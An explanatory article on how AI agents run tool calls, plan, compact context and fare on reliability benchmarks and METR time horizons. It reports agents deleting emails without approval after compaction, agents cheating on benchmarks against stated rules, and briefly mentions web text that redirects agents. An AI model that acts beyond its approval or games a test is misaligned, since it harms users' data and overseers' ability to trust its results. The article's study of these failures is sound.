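# How AI agents carry out tasks of many steps with web access and code execution: reliability, error recovery and permissions

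## What is an AI agent, and what happens when it uses a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses another action until it stops or someone stops it. Its actions can include searching the web, running a program, editing a file or sending a message. Unlike a chatbot that answers from memory and only produces text, an agent can change the computer it runs on or other people's computers.

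Researchers have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a broad one that includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The distinction between agents and chatbots is also unclear in products. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT involved at least one outside tool. A turn here is one request from the user plus everything that happens before the reply.

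### The loop

The model cannot open a file or visit a web page. It takes in text (and often images) and produces text, and ordinary software around it, the harness, does the rest. Anthropic's *How tool use works* calls the arrangement a contract: the developer lists the operations on offer, the model decides when to ask for one, and other software carries it out. One trip around the loop goes like this:

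1. The user types a request. The harness adds it to a text that already holds general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a few facts, such as which folder the agent is working in.
2. The model reads all of this and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments for it.
3. The harness checks the call against its permission rules. It can let the call through, refuse it, or pause and ask the user (an approval prompt).
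4. If the call passes, the harness executes it.
5. The harness appends the output, or the error message, to the text.
6. The model reads the whole text again, new result included, and produces the next call. When it produces a message with no tool call in it, the loop ends.

The OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that a single request can set off hundreds of calls. The Codex harness resends the accumulated record to the model each time, so the record serves as the agent's working memory. The record has to fit into the context window, the most text the model can take into account at once. When it gets too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

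Bolin writes that before the user's first message, Codex inserts a note telling the model which folders it may write to, what network access it has and when it should ask for permission. Because the note is only text, the model may fail to follow it. Codex also has a sandbox, an environment whose limits the operating system enforces whatever the model produces. But the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

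### What a tool looks like to the model

The example below describes an invented tool that looks up exchange rates. It is written in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and its layout follows Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used standard.

```json
{
  "name": "get_exchange_rate",
  "description": "Average exchange rate for one month",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
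    "properties": {
      "from":  { "type": "string" },
      "to":    { "type": "string" },
      "month": { "type": "string", "description": "e.g. 2026-03" }
    },
    "required": ["from", "to", "month"]
  }
}
```

To use it, the model names the tool and fills in the arguments. The software then sends a request like this one, minus some bookkeeping fields:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
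  "params": {
    "name": "get_exchange_rate",
    "arguments": { "from": "EUR", "to": "USD", "month": "2026-03" }
  }
}
```

The tool returns its answer as text or structured data, with a flag that marks whether it reported an error. The model never receives the tool's code. If this tool actually returned the rate on the last day of the month, its description would be wrong but no error would appear. The only sign of the problem would be numbers that looked slightly off.

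### Kinds of tool

Web search returns a list of pages, and a fetch tool returns the text of one of them. A browser tool also lets the agent click, fill in forms and use an account that the user has logged into. Other tools connect to an external service through its API (application programming interface), the set of requests the service accepts from other programs. An agent can use these tools to look up a customer, create a calendar entry or issue a refund. Code execution lets the model write a short program and see its output. A command line accepts typed instructions to the operating system, so the agent can do nearly everything a person can do on the machine without a mouse. With screen control, the model receives a picture of the screen and responds with keystrokes or a click at a specific position.

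Anthropic runs web searches, page fetches and one kind of code execution on its own servers. Its command-line, file-editing and screen-control tools run on the customer's systems, where a bad command can affect the customer's own files.

How much a tool can do matters even more. Someone who lets an agent use the exchange-rate tool knows roughly what may follow, but giving it the command line allows it to delete folders, install software and, if the machine is online, contact any server in the world. Such broad tools are becoming more common. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute sorted 177,436 public tools into those that gather information, those that help with reasoning and those that act on something outside. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because of general-purpose tools that operate a browser or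 a whole computer. Stein measured use by downloads, which were available for about a fifth of the servers that supply these tools, and a download shows that somebody installed a tool, not that an agent called it.

Most of this variety now comes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard whose format appears above. A company that wants agents to reach its service runs an MCP server, a program that lists its tools on request and executes calls to them. Any harness that supports the protocol can then use those tools, without a custom connection for each pairing of agent and service. The protocol stores nothing between calls, so if an agent is filling a shopping basket, the server returns a label for the basket and the model has to repeat that label in every later call. In July 2026 MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model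 Context Protocol, 2026).

A skill is a folder of written instructions for one kind of task, such as formatting a team's quarterly report, and sometimes includes scripts and reference files. The agent loads it when the task comes up. Anthropic turned its skill format into an open standard in December 2025. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, found the standard short enough to read in a few minutes and rather under-specified. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of Codex's weekly users who invoked a skill rose from 5.4% in the week to March 1, 2026, to 26.6% in the week to June 11.

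### An example: the sales chart

Suppose a user asks an agent to chart the company's monthly sales in dollars. The figures sit in a local file, `sales.csv`, in euros, and the exchange rates have to come from the web. A plausible run looks like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens `sales.csv` from the command line | Ten months of sales in euros | Only reads |
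| 2 | Searches the web for monthly rates | A link to a central bank's table | Only reads, but the search terms leave the machine |
| 3 | Fetches the table | Ten monthly averages | Only reads |
| 4 | Runs code that converts the figures and saves them as `sales_usd.csv` | A new file | Changes something; deleting the file undoes it |
| 5 | Runs code that draws the chart | An error: the plotting package is missing | Changes nothing |
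| 6 | Asks to install the package; the user approves | The package and several others it depends on | Changes something; removing the packages may not undo everything their code did |
| 7 | Runs the drawing code again and saves `chart.png` | An image file | Cannot be undone: it replaces last quarter's chart, and no copy exists |
| 8 | Opens the image to check it | A chart with ten bars | Only reads |

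Only step 7 does damage, though it looks the most routine. The call saves a picture under a given name, just like the harmless save in step 4. This save is irreversible because of the state of the folder, which the call does not include. Checking the folder first or using a new file name would have prevented the loss.

When the package is missing in step 5, the agent can recover in several ways. It can ask the user, request an installation (which has its own risks because it brings in third-party code), or draw a cruder chart with the software already on the machine. It could also upload the sales figures to a free charting website, which would produce the chart but disclose the company's revenue to an outsider without anyone's consent. A program that checks only whether `chart.png` exists would rate all of these recoveries equally.

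### Reading, changing and not being able to change back

MCP lets tool suppliers label whether a tool is read-only, whether it is destructive, whether it is safe to repeat with the same arguments, and whether it reaches into the outside world. These labels cover the differences described above. Without them, the default assumption is that the tool changes things, perhaps destructively, that a second call may do further harm, and that the tool reaches into the outside world. A harness can use the labels to decide when to interrupt the user, for instance by allowing read-only calls and asking about destructive ones.

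The labels are only hints, as the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) stress in a post from March. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it, so the harness must not rely on labels from an untrusted server. For guarantees, the maintainers point to sandboxes and network controls. The labels also apply to a whole tool rather than to individual calls, so they don't suit the command line, where one label has to cover both opening `sales.csv` and erasing the folder it sits in. Even a tool that only reads can be unsafe, because a web page can contain text meant to redirect the agent, and the agent takes in that text along with the exchange rates.

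Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, drawn at random from customers' traffic, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that average rate, a run of a hundred calls would include roughly one irreversible call, but these calls surely cluster in certain jobs, so many long runs will have none. Claude classified each call without seeing the whole run or the customer's systems, so it could not check, for example, whether a backup of `chart.png` existed. Some of the calls may also have been simulations, which would tend to inflate the 0.8% figure.

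### How agents got here, and how much people use them

The loop predates most of the products built on it. In *ReAct*, published in October 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues prompted a Google language model to alternate written reasoning with actions and to read the result of each action before going on. For factual questions it had three actions: look up a Wikipedia entry, find a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. In a text-based household game and a mock web shop, the method beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 and 10 percentage points, though the prompt held only one or two examples. It could also get stuck repeating the same thought and action, a failing that users of later agents may recognise. In February 2023 researchers at Meta presented Toolformer, a model they trained to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into its own text. That June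 OpenAI introduced function calling, which let a developer describe a function and get back a name and arguments in JSON. Anthropic released a tool for controlling the screen in October 2024 (AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* still lists the version dated October 22) and published MCP the following month.

Johnston and colleagues' study of Codex gives the most detailed picture of current use. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, but fewer than 1% of the individual customers active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the preceding 28 days, compared with 17.3% of those on business accounts and nearly everyone at OpenAI. The few individual customers who used Codex did so heavily, and it produced 16.5% of all the text that the two products generated for individual customers. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on June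 11. The heaviest 1% of users there had it working for about 71 hours or more in a day, which is possible only with several agents running at once.

People are also giving agents longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. A language model estimated these durations from the text of requests by a random 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI's own summary, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), therefore treats the thresholds as a guide to the trend rather than as exact.

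OpenAI both sells Codex and measured its use. Four of the study's six authors list OpenAI as their main or joint employer, and the other two, both business-school academics, worked on it as paid contractors. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* objects that no third party has verified the figures and that they don't measure the quality of the work. The growth is credible, since Stein's download counts, from a government institute with nothing to sell, also suggest that agents are increasingly taking actions. The objection about quality is harder to dismiss, because Johnston and colleagues counted what users asked for, and a user who requests eight hours of work may get back work that is finished, half-finished, or only looks finished.

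## How do agents plan a task of many steps?

The agent in the sales-chart example never wrote a plan, so it found out that the plotting package was missing only when it tried to draw the chart. Other agents write a full plan before they start, try several plans and keep the best result, or hand parts of the job to other agents. All these methods use the same loop of tool calls, but they differ in how far ahead the model plans and how much of the work a single record has to hold.

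### One step at a time

Most agents are still built on ReAct, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail. In ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced, the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. The method's strength is that each decision can draw on everything that has happened so far, including errors such as a missing package.

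*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three drawbacks: the agent does not look past the next action, it can get stuck in loops, and rereading the whole history at every call is expensive. The first drawback explains the lost chart, because nothing prompts the agent to think about the name `chart.png` until it saves the file.

ReAct may not have given models an ability to plan. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's gains in tasks such as a text-based household game to the worked examples in the prompt, which closely resembled the task. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could hurt performance. Agents still use the ReAct loop, probably because it is such a simple way to run tools.

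### Writing the plan first

In the plan-first method, the model lists the steps and then carries them out, sometimes with a cheaper model doing the execution. For the chart, the steps might be to read the sales, get the rates, convert the figures, draw the chart and check it. The user can read the plan before the agent starts, and independent steps, such as reading the file and fetching the rates, can run at the same time. The plan fails if it relies on a false assumption, such as that the machine has plotting software. The agent must then replan or continue with a plan that no longer fits.

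The best evidence for planning ahead comes from *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026). The study described 50 planning problems in ordinary language, ten of them impossible to solve, and checked every action against a hidden formal model of the rules. Some systems had to submit a complete plan. Others acted one call at a time, and a single illegal action ended the run. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable problems with a complete plan, but only 40% by acting one call at a time.

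The acting agents could have fetched the same description, written the same plan and executed it, so the environment does not explain the gap. They changed the environment far more often than they checked its current state, and most of their failures came from attempting an action whose requirements were not met. Still, the test favours planning ahead, because the written description covered everything that mattered. On a real computer, nobody tells the agent in advance which packages are missing. One of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was also rather old.

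Agents often don't follow the plans they write. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) write a plan and then work through it in an ordinary ReAct loop. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the agents carried out all the planned steps in order in only 12% to 25% of runs, depending on the model. On WebArena, a set of tasks on mock websites, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. They followed longer plans less often. In the household game ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B followed about half of its plans of four or five steps and 5% of those with six or seven.

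Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, when the harness imposed the chosen way of planning instead of only showing the plan to the model. This suggests that many of the departures from the plan were mistakes, though leaving a plan can be sensible, such as when the package turns out to be missing.

Planning also uses tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and takes time. *Prefix Executability* (2026) tested a method in which a verifier checks the plan and the planner revises it before the agent acts. On airline and retail tasks with GPT-5.4, the method used about 14% more tokens than ReAct and took 46% longer.

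A plan that divides the work badly can lead to more wrong answers and more steps than having no plan. *VReAct* (2026), a pilot study, found that only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan gave the right answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without one. The planned runs also took 43% more steps. Splitting a budget of twelve steps among four subtasks left three for each, which was enough to search, read and answer, but not to search again if the first search failed. The study had only 27 runs, from several configurations, so it is more useful as a warning about step budgets than as a judgment of planning in general.

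### Trying several plans

An agent can also generate several plans and choose among them. In Tree of Thoughts, the best-known version, the model explores branching lines of reasoning before it commits to an answer. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that Tree of Thoughts used over ten times as many tokens as asking for a plan, and that methods that used fewer tokens did at least as well. The more elaborate prompting strategies they tested used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as the simpler ones, with no clear gain.

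Oota and colleagues tested a form of search in which the agent actually executes every candidate plan and a judge picks the best run. This was the strongest method on ALFWorld, a simulated household that can be reset before each attempt. In a user's real folder, changes from one attempt remain for the next. If an agent tried three ways of drawing the sales chart there, the first attempt to save `chart.png` would overwrite last quarter's version. This kind of search therefore needs a disposable copy of the files, but a copy can't undo sent emails or payments.

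An agent that makes several attempts at a task also has to recognise the best one. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten leading models in which sampling more attempts did not reliably help, because the agent often could not identify the attempt that had solved the task.

### Delegating to subagents

A lead agent can split the task and give each part to a subagent, which runs its own loop and keeps its own record. *Slipstream* (2026) points out that subagents return short results, whereas a single agent accumulates the full history of the work. In the chart example, a subagent could search for the exchange rates and return ten numbers, so the lead agent would not have to read the central bank's web pages.

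The weak point in delegating work to subagents is the handover. If the lead agent asks for "monthly rates", the subagent may return the rate on the last day of each month instead of the average. Those numbers would look plausible, so the lead agent would have no sign of the error. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, which found that the gains over a single agent were often minimal. About 42% of the failures came from poor specification, such as vague roles, and 37% from agents that worked on conflicting assumptions or failed to pass on information. The rest came from faulty checking or from stopping at the wrong time.

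Delegation can still help. In experiments by Oota and colleagues, it was the best method on SWE-bench Verified, though no method was best in every case. For every combination of model and benchmark, letting the model choose a method for each task did worse than using the best single method throughout. However, developers can only identify that method after testing them all.

### When the record outgrows the context window

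Agents have three main ways to keep track of work that is too long for the context window. They can keep a task list, which the model updates as it finishes items. They can save notes and partial results in files and reread them later. And when the record of the work approaches the window's limit, the harness can have a model replace it with a summary, which is called compaction.

Codex's instruction for compaction, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), is to write a handover note for another model, covering progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, what remains to be done, and any data needed to continue. The note therefore carries the task list forward. Each summary builds on the previous one, as *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains, so a detail left out once is usually lost for good.

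Summaries do little harm to the work itself. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied how early compaction began on long research and programming tasks. At the earliest setting, the OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 at reproducing research papers with early compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction. The samples were small, with two runs per task and only three papers. A plausible explanation for why summaries do little harm is that the agent's code is still on the disk, so the agent can read it again.

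A prohibition usually exists only in the conversation. In one of the benchmarks, agents had to rebuild a program and were not allowed to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. On average, the first summary of the conversation omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the instruction for summarizing explicitly asked for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The omissions do not explain why agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

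Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave 269 instructions. The summaries kept 81% of them. They dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If the user in the chart example had said "don't overwrite anything in this folder" an hour earlier, that instruction would have been among the most likely to be lost.

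In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary left out the instruction to wait for approval.

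In the wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints, compared with 81% in the coding sessions. One reason is that the tests mostly used open-weight models to write the summaries and often placed a single instruction among about 100,000 tokens of other material. These conditions can't be the whole explanation, because constraints taken from real bug reports survived at most 28.6% of the time. A simple fix kept more than 90% of the constraints by using a separate program step to extract them and attach them to each summary.

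### Choosing among many tools

A harness can describe a dozen tools to the model in full. Descriptions of thousands of tools would leave no room for anything else, so the agent has to search for tools before it can use them. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) tests this skill with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools.

A typical task gives the agent one piece of information and asks for another that no single tool can supply. The agent might have to use a customer's ID to find an order, the order to find a return request, and the request to find the status of the refund. The shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls, and the agent has at most 100 turns. It can search for tools that accept the information it has, produce the information it wants, or do both. The values are stored in a database and can't be guessed, and an answer counts only if the agent obtained it through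 valid calls.

Only 185 of the tools are sound. Another 925 are decoys whose descriptions admit that they are outdated or unreliable. The remaining 555 are for a harder version of the test, in which the software secretly removes tools that the agent needs and puts one of each of these in their place:

- a tool that looks right but returns an error message;
- a tool that looks right but silently returns nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna";
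- a tool with a related but different function, such as one that looks up the status of the order instead of the refund.

At least one route to the answer always stays open.

Without blocking, Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 77.06% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.08%, Gemini-3.5-Flash 52.19%, GPT-5.4 51.90% and Llama-3.3-70B 18.96%. The other five models solved 3.07% or less. With blocking, GPT-5.4 fell to around 30% when one route remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest one. Silent failures were the most harmful. After GPT-5.4 received a nonsense value, it used that value in a later call 55.9% of the time, but no model ever used an error message that way. When agents stopped with a wrong answer, telling them to keep going, up to five times, raised the share of tasks solved by less than five percentage points for most models.

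Liu and colleagues also found that even without blocking, in 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, took a wrong turn and never made progress again. In failed runs across the four models they analysed, the agent had already found a useful tool before 78% of its unproductive calls. It tended to pick tools from its latest searches, even when an earlier search had turned up a better one.

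The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 usually gave up, although the prompt stated that every task had a solution. Gemini-3.5-Flash kept searching until it ran out of turns. Llama-3.3-70B mostly gave wrong answers. This is the worst outcome for users, because a wrong answer is harder to recognize as a failure than giving up or running out of turns.

The benchmark covers one artificial shop, and its search function is tidier than a real tool catalogue. Liu and colleagues tested no Claude model, and their results predate the current models from OpenAI and Google. The scores are probably out of date, but the advantage of an error message over a silent failure seems less likely to disappear with newer models.

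### Common planning errors

Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed papers covering 19 benchmarks. They highlight three planning errors in TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips under many conditions at once. Agents lose sight of the whole task while working on one part, fail to look up information when they need it, and lose track of which conditions they have already met. GPT-4 produced an acceptable trip plan 0.6% of the time, though it often met individual conditions. A later reasoning model reached about 10%, and the best system that added outside programs to check the plans reached about 65%. On another benchmark, models often invented a missing detail when they should have asked the user for it.

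Many of these figures come from models that are now old. The synthesis also reports real progress, above all in choosing the right tool for a single request, in short web tasks and in well-specified coding. But Soni (July 2026), in *ToolFailBench*, found gaps even in choosing the right tool. Soni tested models on 1,000 short tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model is likely to remember. The other 250 need no tool.

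Soni counted four kinds of error, all of which could occur in the chart example. The agent could skip a needed tool and convert the sales with exchange rates from memory. It could fetch the current rates and then ignore them. It could invent a result, such as a rate for a month missing from the bank's table. Or it could call a tool needlessly, for instance by searching the web for the number of months in a year. The table gives the results, in percent, for six of the 19 models in the main comparison.

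| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped it | Ignored the result | Invented a result | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

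The last column covers the 250 tasks that need no tool, and the others cover the 750 that do. Skipping the tool was the most common error for nearly every model, and the two Llama models made almost all of the needless calls. Size does not explain the needless calls, since Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B and made none. A fixed set of rules and two language models labelled each answer by majority vote, so some labels will be wrong.

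Each task ends after one round of tool use, so the benchmark doesn't measure how a skipped lookup affects later steps. It also leaves out the larger GPT-5.4 and all the newest models. And it rewards a model for using a tool's output over its own memory, which is usually right for a share price or an exchange rate. But in PlanBench-XL, the same reliance on tools lets invalid results, such as a refund status of "tuna", into the next call.

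## How likely is an agent to finish a long task?

A wrong value does most of its damage later, when other steps build on it, so a long task can fail even if the agent gets nearly every step right. The simplest estimate of the risk assumes that all n steps must succeed and that each has the same probability p of success, regardless of what happened before. The chance of finishing is then p^n. By this estimate, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

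That estimate treats every error as fatal. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, only a fraction (1 − p)(1 − r) of its steps do lasting harm, and the chance of finishing becomes:

```
(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n
```

If the same agent repairs nine out of ten errors, it makes one lasting error per 1,000 steps instead of one per 100 and finishes the 100-step task about 90% of the time.

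| Steps in the task | Chance of finishing with no repairs | Chance of finishing with nine errors in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Repairing nine errors in ten therefore lets the agent take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of finishing. But an agent can only repair errors it notices, and GPT-5.4 used more than half of the nonsense values it received in PlanBench-XL. The formula also counts any repair that lets the work continue, even one that nobody authorised, such as uploading the sales figures to a charting website.

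### Why steps are not independent

Real steps vary in difficulty. An agent that always succeeds at 99 steps and always fails at the hundredth has an average success rate of 99% per step, but it never finishes. Errors can also share a cause. If the agent in the sales-chart example fetches month-end exchange rates instead of monthly averages, it converts the figures for all ten months incorrectly.

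Such clustering can make p^n too low as well as too high. Suppose an agent makes one error per run on average, but the errors come ten at a time in a tenth of the runs. The other 90% of runs finish without an error, compared with the 37% expected if errors were independent.

Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with an artificial task in which a model looks up numbers in a supplied list and keeps a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any mistake is one of execution. When they planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the model became more likely to get later turns wrong. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it.

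Most current agents run on reasoning models, so this effect is probably weaker now than it was in 2025. Keeping a running total is also much simpler than real work. A coding agent, for example, has to build on the faulty code it wrote an hour ago, however carefully it reasons about the next step. Success rates from short tests can therefore overstate how often agents finish long tasks, even when the individual steps look equally hard.

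### METR's time horizon

Most real tasks have no fixed number of steps. One agent may convert the sales figures with a single program, and another may make ten separate calls. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that METR estimates an agent has a 50% chance of completing.

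METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

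The agent then makes six runs at each task. Software scores the results, and people review runs that look like cheating. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rates:

```
S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
```

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which S(t) is 0.5), and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which S(t) is 0.8. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons if their values of β differ.

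A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about 50% of the time overall on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

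### How fast horizons grow, and how uncertain they are

METR's original data showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the horizon grows roughly sevenfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, update of November 20, 2026) found that the capabilities most useful for AI research were still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

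Models did worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding successful attempts. This is easiest when software can check the result at once, which isn't possible for a choice of research direction.

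The doubling time is more certain than the time horizon of any particular model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

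METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 61 hours. The original estimate was 14.5 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to about 8 or 20 hours. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The November update adds much longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

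Cheating creates another kind of uncertainty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could not give a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR also found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Testing on more tasks would not solve this problem, because the estimate depends on whether breaking the rules counts as finishing.

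### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length, but it does not explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task, however far it has got. The chance of finishing is then p^n, with n counting minutes instead of steps.

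The 50% horizon, h, then works like the half-life of a radioactive element, and the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord's model also fixes the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. If h is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is the length t at which 0.5^(t/h) equals 0.8, so t/h = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.322. When Ord wrote, the best model METR had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Their ratio is about 0.25, which is close enough to 0.322 given the noise.

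Newer models fit the prediction less well. The prediction is the 50% horizon multiplied by 0.322. The table uses figures that Metavert took from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon (95% interval) | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 49 min (21–105) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 66 min (32–132) | 0.19 |
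| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 70 min (27–170) | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 min | 90 min (52–159) | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 min | 54 min (24–109) | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 min | 186 min (96–402) | 0.18 |

Four of the six predictions fall inside METR's intervals, and the one for GPT-5.4 falls outside by a minute. But all six are too long, by factors of 1.4 to 3.3. The models attempted the same tasks, so the six results are not independent. Still, anyone who assumes a constant failure rate when deciding how much work to give an agent will probably give it too much.

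Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task:

```
S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)
```

λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k to be around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the ratios in the table. Because k is lower for people, their success rate falls more slowly on very long tasks than that of an agent with the same 50% horizon.

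A failure rate that falls over time does not show that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task, because the rate can also fall when runs on harder tasks fail early. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 90% risk. In the first hour, 50% of the runs fail. Most of the remaining runs are on the easier tasks, so only 18% of them fail in the second hour, even though the hourly risk for each task has not changed.

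*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this point for METR's curves and proposes a test that uses repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed exactly as often as one run of a two-hour task. This holds even when some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. In METR's original data, for all five leading models tested, two runs of a task both succeeded more often than one run of a task twice as long, which counts against a constant or falling failure rate.

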